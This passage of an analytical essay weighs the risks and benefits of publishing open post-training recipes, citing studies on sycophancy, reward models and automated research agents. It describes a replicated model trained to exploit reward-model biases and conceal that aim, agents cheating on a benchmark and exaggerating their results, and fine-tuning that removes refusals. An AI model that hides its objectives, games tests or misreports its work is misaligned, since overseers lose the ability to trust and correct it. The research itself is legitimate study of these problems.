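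A simple calculation gives similar numbers. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% more money would produce about one extra week of progress (52 × 0.02), and a year with 5% more would produce 2.6 weeks. Extra money usually buys less progress than that. If 10% more spending bought only 4% more progress (an invented figure), the gain would be between 0.4 and 1.0 weeks, close to Christiano's estimate for a single year. Over five years, the same percentage rise would gain two to five weeks. A gain of one or two weeks from a lasting rise therefore implies either that returns diminish more strongly or that the extra $10 billion becomes a smaller share of a growing total.

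For the ChatGPT release as a whole, Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, so he gave it a multiplier of about three to five. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, that gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.

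The larger disagreement was over RLHF's share. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures means at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

These inputs are all estimates rather than measurements. Habryka reached his $10 billion by assuming that AI investment varies by about half from year to year and that about half of this variation depends on products. Products would then account for $50–125 billion, and he thought it plausible that ChatGPT accounted for 8–20% of that. The figure for total investment is also doubtful. One reader calculated that if each of four big technology companies had invested $50 billion in 2023, each would have had to hire around 55,000 people,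 when their entire workforces were between about 100,000 and 200,000. If the true total was $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a 10% rise, or about five weeks in a year under the proportional rule.

The $10 billion figure also doesn't account for the possibility that a similar product would have appeared anyway. Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT moved forward in time, and by how long. If a similar product would have appeared six months later, the extra investment lasts for six months instead of indefinitely, and the one-year estimates fall by half.

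### Whether imitation was a good substitute

Christiano's claim about imitation is easier to check. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. Another participant found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from its first day. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

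In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that soon gave users hostile replies. Habryka thought it showed what happens without RLHF, and considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Both relied on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.

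LIMA, the Meta-led model tuned on 1,000 examples, is better evidence because its developers published the method. It usually matched or beat text-davinci-003 without any preference training, which supports Christiano's view as far as ordinary quality is concerned. But it was unreliable with malicious prompts, and a large company may care more about a model's worst answers than its average ones. Habryka was probably right that this concern made RLHF commercially valuable, even if imitation could produce most of what impressed people.

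CarperAI released trlX, its RLHF library, a month before ChatGPT came out, so at least one outside group wanted RLHF before there was a hit product to copy. However, CarperAI was following OpenAI's published method. The release therefore shows that RLHF spread quickly after publication, but it is weak evidence of how soon someone else would have invented it.

### From inventing a method to copying it

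The argument that someone else would have done it anyway is stronger for any one replication project than for the original research. Once OpenAI had published InstructGPT, nobody had to discover whether RLHF worked on a large language model, and many groups had the skills to try it.

The estimate of extra investment applies poorly to open replications. ChatGPT attracted money because it showed what the public would use. StableVicuna and OpenAssistant came after that was known, so they are unlikely to have raised investment nearly as much. The main benefit Christiano describes is also smaller for a replication, which lets more people examine a method but can't be the first to show that it is practical.

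Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would bring more organizations into the race and make regulation harder, though another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller rivals. Habryka's concern applies strongly to open replication, since the open projects were trying to increase the number of people who could build assistants. It is therefore more useful to ask when a given group could first have had a comparable model by some other route than to estimate how many weeks closer open replication brings AGI.

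### The gaps between closed methods and open copies

For four well-known cases, the dates are as follows. The third column gives the first comparable model whose finished weights a company released.

| Closed method or product | Open copy | Company's tuned weights | Which was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | StableVicuna, April 2023 | Llama 2 chat, July 2023 | Open copy, by 3 months |
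| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Alpaca, March 2023 | Llama 2 chat, July 2023 | Open copy, by 4 months |
| Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Tülu 3, November 2024 | Llama 3.1's own assistants, July 2024 | Company, by 4 months |
| OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, September 2024 | Olmo 3, November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Company, by 10 months |

The result depends on which copy one chooses. The table uses Olmo 3 because it covered every stage, although smaller open recipes for reasoning models appeared earlier in 2025. Alpaca reproduced ChatGPT's style more than its abilities.

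The dates suggest that open replication brought a free, downloadable chat assistant forward by three or four months in 2023, but did not bring forward a capable reasoning model. The estimate of three or four months could be too high, because StableVicuna was weaker than the largest Llama 2 chat model, or too low, if the excitement over models like Alpaca encouraged Meta to release its own assistant. The main obstacle seems to have been the lack of a suitable base model. The InstructGPT method had been public for a year, but Alpaca appeared less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA.

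DPO doesn't fit in the table because it began as open research at Stanford, and Meta later used it to post-train Llama 3. It mostly saved money and effort for companies that already had a working RLHF system. Small groups gained more, since many had not managed to run RLHF at all. If Hugging Face had not shown with Zephyr that DPO worked well, somebody else would probably have done so before long, because the method needed so little equipment. But several months had passed before Zephyr without a convincing success.

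Ai2's release of Tülu 3 mattered much more to people who wanted the recipe itself. Meta's assistants were already available, so the release made little difference to anyone who only wanted a chatbot. But Meta had not released the data that shaped its assistants, so a researcher who wanted to know which examples weaken a model's refusals had no substitute. This is probably the best answer to the objection that if a release does little harm because others would soon have matched it, it must also do little for research. Finished weights replace a recipe for most users and for most people who would misuse a model, but not for people who study training. Nor do they replace it for a company with its own base model, and such a company may well use the recipe to build a competitor.

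### Other routes to the same models

By 2026, strong models became public mainly through companies releasing their own weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. The institute had tested Chinese models from April, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, seemed considerably stronger. An open recipe raises the highest level of public capability only if it produces a better model than the open-weight models already available. Lambert thinks open recipes are as far behind the companies' recipes as ever, which suggests that they rarely produce one.

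Fine-tuning services already sell some of the engineering that an open recipe provides. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo since August 2023, and in October 2025 the startup Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, which runs training jobs on open-weight models for people without their own GPUs. The customer supplies the data and chooses the training method, and the company runs the machines. Unlike the publisher of a recipe, the company can inspect a customer's activity and close the account. OpenAI's customers also never receive the weights. But public training code matters less when these services are available, and good training data remains the scarce part of the recipe.

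Capability can also spread through distillation, which the American government has accused Moonshot of using on a large scale. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models covertly. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. According to Uren, Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and expects it to matter less as training pipelines change.

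The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kratsios accuses Moonshot of taking American companies' outputs, while Ball and Lambert discuss how much that helped. Ball's remark carries some extra weight because his employer would benefit if people attributed Chinese progress to copying. Lambert's point is consistent with the evidence from GLM-5.3's training environments. But Alpaca and Rufus-Air showed that distillation works for other parts of post-training. Amazon's team didn't need covert access, because it could use answers from models whose weights were already open.

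Distillation reduces what an open recipe adds, because a group with access to a strong model can generate much of its own training data. The group still needs a recipe for choosing prompts, filtering the answers and deciding what to do after SFT.

### AI agents that do the post-training

Some of that knowledge is now available from AI agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by giving agents a base model, a test on which to raise its score, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU, but no training data or starter code. Agents could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were each paired with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The tests included mathematics, programming, function calling (writing correct commands to other software) and health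 advice.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma 3 4B better at programming. It searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a training script, and removed examples that matched the test. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time, so it cut the number to 20,000 and later settled on 30,000. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the tuned model solved 37% of the test problems, whereas the untuned model had solved none of a sample of 20. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and ten hours on the GPU would cost up to about $30.

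In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned base models and 51.1% for the assistants their developers had built on them. The base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples, which makes the agent's improvement less impressive. Agents did much better when the target was narrow. One raised Gemma's score on function calling to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant, although Google was training a general-purpose model and the agent was training for a single test. Some agents cheated, in some cases by downloading an assistant that someone else had already tuned.

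Scores rose quickly over the following months. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from a group of Chinese universities and Alibaba, describes a system of several agents that reached 39.0% in November using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. On this measure, the best agents had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official assistants in March, and 72% by November. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that agents succeed on only one narrow test at a time. In this study, an agent had to improve a model on six tests at once, with 20 hours on one GPU. It raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model from 18.1 to 53.8, compared with 69.5 for the official Qwen assistant. The resulting model slightly beat the official assistant at programming (79.9 against 77.4) but did much worse on competition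 mathematics (3.3 against 53.3).

These are small models, and a single GPU is far fewer than the hundreds Amazon used for Rufus-Air. None of the seven tests checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, so although an agent can include refusal training, it has no reason to unless its user asks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that the best methods agents devised for reducing measured safety faults outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers.

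### What agents do to the value of published know-how

Much of the agents' success comes from published research. TrainExplorer consults a library of over 300 research papers to plan its experiments. When its developers removed the planning stage on one base model, the average score fell from 37.8 to 32.5. The papers may not explain the whole drop, because removing the stage also removed the plan itself. Even so, the agents probably depend on the literature more than the drop suggests, because their language model had already learned much of it in training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further by generating large numbers of post-training tasks and training agents on them, so that the skill becomes part of the model.

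Inventing a method is a different task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new post-training technique without internet access. The experiment compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, which would cost $6,000 at the $2 hourly rate used earlier.

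Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and in the same amount of time it achieved 15%. Sol seems to have adapted existing methods to do this. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their reports contained little or no mention of the repeats.

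Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failures. Fable 5 also failed to fully match the original result when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Astra was also a stronger model, so we can't tell exactly how much knowing about SDPO helped. The comparison still suggests that a published idea helps an agent much more than a large computing budget without one, and that implementing the idea remains difficult.

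These results suggest that releasing another standard recipe would spread little new capability. Someone who wants to fine-tune a small model for one task can have an agent build a workable pipeline from public material in a day, for perhaps $50. Withholding another guide to SFT or DPO would hardly slow that person down, since the papers are public and many models have learned their contents.

Publishing a method that nobody else has found, however, may spread more capability now than it would have in 2023. Before agents, a paper on post-training was useful mainly to people with the skill to implement it. An agent that can implement even part of it makes the same paper useful to many more people, and sooner. Including working code may spread the capability further, because the code removes the step at which Epoch's agents kept failing. Safety techniques may also spread further, because agents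 could help more developers adopt them.

Careful replication also keeps some of its value because agents do not yet report their own results reliably, a problem that has little to do with secrecy. Epoch's staff had to check every result because the agents exaggerated their success, and a user without their expertise could not have done so. That user can rely more on a recipe that people have tested, with its failures written down, than on an agent's own report.

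## What safety research has come from open pipelines

Safety researchers also use tested recipes, but much of the safety work that people credit to open models did not require one. A researcher can question a chatbot through a company's paid service to find out how often it flatters users. Changing a model's internal activity to see how its answers change requires the weights. Only questions about training itself, such as which examples led a model to flatter users, require the data, the code and copies of the model from before and after each stage.

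The direct evidence that open pipelines help safety research comes from studies of training. Research that used only downloaded weights depended on Meta and Alibaba releasing their models, and would have been possible even if nobody had published a training recipe.

### What Anthropic's preference data contained

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, which were part of the data behind StableVicuna and had by then helped train more than 200 models. To build the harmless part, Anthropic had crowd workers try to provoke a model into harmful replies and mark the more harmful of two replies. The other reply became the preferred one, even if it was also harmful. Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm.

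The auditors read about 4,200 of these preferred replies, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. DPO trains the model to favor all three kinds of reply over their alternatives, without distinguishing between them.

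Chehbouni and colleagues then chose three older models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, because they had little prior safety training. They trained each model with SFT and DPO on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full set, and a filtered set without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

Models trained on the helpful part of the data refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests, while those trained on the full set refused between 44% and 63%. The data did some of what Anthropic intended, but the models trained on the full set also refused between 16% and 34% of safe requests. One of these, a version of GPT-2, refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Filtering out the identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals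 of safe requests from 34% to 23%, but it also cut its refusals of unsafe ones from 61% to 49%, and it didn't reduce another model's refusals of safe requests. The association between identity terms and harm seems to explain only some of the refusals of safe requests.

The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". After training on the full set, GPT-2 used "sorry" in 20% of its answers, sometimes to say that it hadn't understood the question. So some of its apparent caution was probably incompetence that it had learned from the failed replies crowd workers preferred.

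The models are small and old, and the auditors labelled each reply themselves, only once. But they could trace the refusals back to the data, which nobody could have done by querying a finished chatbot. The harmless comparisons add very little capability, so this benefit probably had little downside.

### What reward models learn from the same data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the large AI conference AAAI, examined reward models that had learned from Anthropic's comparisons. OpenAssistant had published two versions of a small reward model, having trained the earlier one on three datasets about the general quality of answers and the later one on those plus Anthropic's data. The researchers scored all 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs with both versions, so they could see what the extra data had changed.

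They had GPT-4 Turbo label each dialogue for 19 features, including harmlessness, and estimated how much each feature affected the score. Other things being equal, the earlier reward model scored a harmless reply 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, and the later model scored it 2.09 points higher. The earlier model agreed with the human choice in 57% of pairs, and the later one agreed in 74%. The later model still preferred the rejected reply in the other 26%, although it had trained on those comparisons. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not.

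Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. This fits the audit's finding that many of the preferred replies were bad, and suggests that the 26% figure overstates how often the reward model misjudges harm. Revel and colleagues suspected that the reward model's original training text also affected its scores, but they couldn't check because they didn't have that text.

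Outsiders have also used open models to check a result from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too hard against a flawed reward model. Having people judge the answers throughout training would have been expensive, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, optimized a language model against the proxy, and checked the language model's answers with the gold model.

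Too much optimization can lower the answers' score from the gold model while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a regular curve as optimization increased, and that the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The curve's shape depended on whether they used reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

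OpenAI had used its own closed models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the results with models from EleutherAI's open Pythia family and a public reward model as the gold standard. For the best-of-n tests, the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong, because without those errors they found it difficult to optimize hard enough to see over-optimization. The reproduction suggests that over-optimization isn't specific to OpenAI's models. It also gave the researchers a cheap way to test whether combining several reward models, instead of relying on one, would reduce the problem.

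### Finding the stage at which sycophancy appears

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can test Ai2's saved copies from each training stage to see when it appears. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 short prompts, such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. RLVR made little difference.

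The team suspected the preference data, about half of which paired answers from a large and a very small Qwen model. The larger model, which supplied the preferred answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Retraining Olmo 3 on these pairs alone made it more sycophantic than the official DPO version. Retraining it on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half the increase.

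The DPO formula suggests why. It effectively rewards the ways in which an answer is more typical of the model that wrote the preferred answers than of the model that wrote the rejected ones. Let s₁ be how often the first model gives in to users and s₂ how often the second does. The researchers predicted that the trained model's sycophancy would rise with

ln( s₁ / s₂ )

For the two Qwen models, this is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. It would be 0 if the two models were equally sycophantic and −3.1 if their roles were swapped. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions of Olmo 3 on answers from different pairs of models, and this one number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in their sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 35% with the original Qwen pair. Swapping the roles brought it to 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO.

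Reading the data would not have revealed the sycophancy, because only 4% of the examples had more than one turn and only 11 showed a user correcting a fact. The team also tried a method for finding the pairs responsible for a behaviour. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs found this way had eliminated 63% of a different fault. Here, removing 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs barely reduced the sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

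As a remedy, the researchers suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by drawing on a large pool of models. Ai2 had used a pool for Tülu 3, where DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers replaced Tülu 3's answers with answers from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They traced sycophancy through the training of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using three tests on each for a total of nine comparisons. In every comparison, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The team also searched for training examples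 that activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the four datasets that scored highest on this measure came from SFT. SFT also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

The results for Olmo 3 show how much depends on the test:

| Test of Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% | About the same |
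| Drops a correct mathematical or medical answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 84% | 88% | 87% |

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer. They differ mainly on the size of the effect in Olmo 3. Yang's team used stronger rebuttals, some citing evidence, and the model already gave in to them about 60% of the time after SFT. That may have left less room for DPO to make things worse. A company that wants to reduce sycophancy should probably check its SFT data as well as its preference data.

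Other researchers are trying to reduce this dependence on wording. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests models on 81 versions of each question, at 13 points in the training of five model families, including Olmo 2 and Tülu 3.

Evidence about refusals is more consistent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers in 12 copies of Olmo 3 7B. On one test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts, the ordinary assistant to 3.0% after SFT, and the finished assistant to 3.9%. On another, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO increased unsafe answers in both the ordinary and the reasoning versions. This agrees with Goodfire's finding about Olmo 3's preference data and with the fall in Tülu 3's safety scores after SFT. An outsider with only the base model and the finished assistant would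 have seen a large improvement but missed the rise in unsafe answers after SFT. The stages differ in both data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the rise.

### A public copy of a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic has used open post-training methods to make one of its private experiments public. Earlier in 2025, it had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this aim. Researchers use models with deliberate, known flaws, called model organisms, to test whether their methods can detect such flaws. Anthropic found the exercise useful, and some of the resulting methods informed its later checks on production models, but outsiders didn't have the model.

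In December 2025 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. They thought that research on detecting hidden aims would progress faster if more models of this kind were public. They trained it in three stages:

1. **Knowledge of the flaws.** The model read machine-written documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places.
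2. **Exploiting them.** The researchers generated several answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts and scored them by how many biases they exploited. They then ran DPO with the two highest-scoring answers as preferred and the two lowest as rejected.
3. **Hiding the aim.** Claude questioned the model in ways meant to make it confess. The researchers paired answers that revealed the aim with answers that concealed it, and used DPO to train the model to prefer concealment.

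The team left five biases out of the second stage, and the model learned to exploit those as well. It had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not only a list of habits. Before the third stage, the model often revealed this aim when questioned. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew about it. Two indirect techniques had exposed the original model's aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but essentially failed on the copy.

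Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a public sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. They didn't know whether this would have helped an investigator work out the model's aim.

The original experiment used reinforcement learning, but Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO because reinforcement learning can need complicated infrastructure with little open-source support. This suggests that better open tools would let researchers copy private safety experiments more faithfully, although the same tools would also help people who only want more capable models. The project relied on Meta's release of a strong model.

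### Automated alignment researchers

The most ambitious recent project is harder to credit to open pipelines. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the AI agents that outperformed 28 human researchers tried to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

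The agents were scored by how much of the possible improvement they achieved on each of three to five safety tests:

improvement = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, so raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 counted as 50%. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, which is lower when results are uneven. Improvements of 50%, 50% and 10% have an ordinary average of 37% but a geometric mean of 29%, and a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

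For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The check on general ability was fairly loose, though. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five, but the tests were too small for this to count as clear damage. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents made around 150 attempts per fault.

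In a final experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, their best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3's preference data has roughly 300,000 pairs. The agents could change only the training data, so the experiment was a new search on a large model and did not test whether the small-model methods transfer.

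Most of this work needed open weights, public safety tests and published methods, but not a complete recipe. Only two of the ten faults involved Olmo 3. The agents relied heavily on published methods, and 95% of their attempts to reduce power-seeking used preference training, mostly DPO. When the researchers removed the initial literature review for one fault, the improvement fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran each version only once. The project is therefore clearer evidence for publishing methods than for publishing whole pipelines.

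### What surveys of the research literature show

*Modelpedia* (2026) gives a broader view of how common this kind of research is than individual cases can. It catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which a language model extracted from 972 papers accepted at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Its developers chose the papers by keyword ranking. They classed a finding as interventional if the researchers had deliberately changed something inside a model and observed a different output. Nearly all the interventional findings came from open models.

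The result is nearly inevitable, since changing a model's internals requires its weights or some form of fine-tuning access. It also supports open weights rather than open recipes specifically, and the catalogue does not separate safety research from other work. The catalogue probably understates the value of recipes because it includes only claims about models that already existed. It would leave out findings about models that researchers trained themselves, such as the 15 versions of Olmo 3 that the sycophancy researchers trained.

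Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers from across science and identified 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in their research. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several families used at least one open-weight family.

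Researchers use open-weight models a lot, but openness may not be the main reason. Among papers that used a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices, while use of Llama fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than other researchers to choose Chinese open-weight models, but not other open-weight models. Dunivin concludes that price, performance, language and local availability probably matter too. He counted which models researchers used, but did not measure whether they used a recipe or worked on safety.

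### Whether the results apply to larger models

Much of the research on training uses models far smaller than the ones people worry about most. OpenAssistant's reward model had 435 million parameters, and both groups that traced sycophancy worked with models of 8 billion or fewer. Such sizes are typical of research with open weights. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that the median open-weight model whose size they could determine had 8 billion parameters.

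Model size does affect some of these faults. Blank's team found that larger models were often more sycophantic, so a small model may understate the problem or have it for different reasons. Some studies use larger models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and the public model with a hidden objective also has 70 billion parameters. The fixes found by automated researchers still worked in models up to 4.7 times the size, but starting from 2 billion parameters, that would be only about 9 billion.

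The mechanism behind a result is probably more likely to transfer to other models than the exact numbers are. The explanation for Olmo 3's sycophancy follows from the way DPO compares answers and doesn't depend on the size of the model. A developer of a much larger model therefore has good reason to check for the same effect, but shouldn't expect the same rise from 12% to 32%.

Open recipes also don't reveal everything about their origins. Yang's team points out that stronger, closed models wrote much of the SFT data in the pipelines it studied. Those models had already been through preference training. If they passed on their sycophancy, preference training at a company could be the original cause, even though the sycophancy first appears during SFT in the open copy.

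### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Revel's team relied partly on vetted access, because OpenAI's Researcher Access Program let them send GPT-4 Turbo the offensive dialogues they needed it to label. In principle, a company could also have supported the sycophancy study, but it would have had to share its preference data and copies of the model from each stage, and allow 15 further training runs. The work on the unfinished copy of Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a company can run experiments of this kind internally, on a far stronger model than any that outsiders can retrain.

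A company could refuse an outside audit, but nobody needed Anthropic's permission to audit its public data, and the results were unflattering. Two groups could study Olmo 3 independently, disagree, and let readers compare their evidence.

Commercial access already makes old results hard to check. Of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% relied on at least one version since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every version they could date had been shut down. A vetting programme could solve this problem without a public release by promising to preserve old models, but it would also have to preserve the intermediate copies and the training data for as long as anyone might want to repeat the work.

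### How much of the research is about safety

Much of the research that uses open pipelines has little to do with safety. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used Olmo 2's saved stages to study how well a model recalls information from its prompt. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts after SFT and then hardly changed. The study is useful and needed an open pipeline, but it would count as evidence that open pipelines advance safety only if safety were defined very broadly. Pipelines like Rufus-Air, meanwhile, use public data mainly to build better assistants.

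Apparently no one has published a count of how many papers citing Tülu 3, Olmo 3 or any other complete open pipeline are about safety. The nearest substitute is the audit of Anthropic's preference data, in which Chehbouni's team reviewed 100 prominent papers that cited Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare methods of preference training or cited it only as background. Anthropic created the data largely for safety, so the share of safety papers may well be lower for a general-purpose recipe such as Tülu 3. But this share is a poor guide to how people used the data, because papers that cited it only as background may not have used it.

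A few safety papers could still justify a release if they changed how companies train their strongest models, but there is little evidence that any have. Anthropic applied lessons from its hidden-objective experiment to later models, but those lessons came from the private original, not the public copy. The remedy for Olmo 3's sycophancy was published only in August 2026, and it isn't yet clear whether any developer has adopted it.

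## Safeguard removal and evidence of harm

Models learn to refuse requests through training, and someone who holds a model's weights can use further training to remove most of its refusals while leaving its knowledge almost intact. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with dangerous requests. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore publish a less cautious version without noticing.

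### What refusals hold back

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organization FAR.AI, wanted to measure how much danger a model's refusals conceal. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Their estimate of those capabilities multiplies two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

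The accuracy figure comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance figure comes from a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 35% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%, and that removing safeguards raises both models' compliance with dangerous requests from 10% to 90%. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, the small model's score rises by 28 points, from 3.5 to 31.5, and the large model's rises by 60, from 7.5 to 67.5. Compliance changed equally in both models, so the large model's bigger increase comes from its higher accuracy.

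Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap widened as the models grew. A method for removing safeguards that does little damage today can therefore do more when someone applies it to next year's model, just as an open training recipe gives better results on a better base model.

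The measure is rough. A model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing at random, so the smallest models look more dangerous than they are. Choosing the right option also takes much less ability than carrying out an attack. A better test would pair realistic attack requests with expert answers, but the team knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

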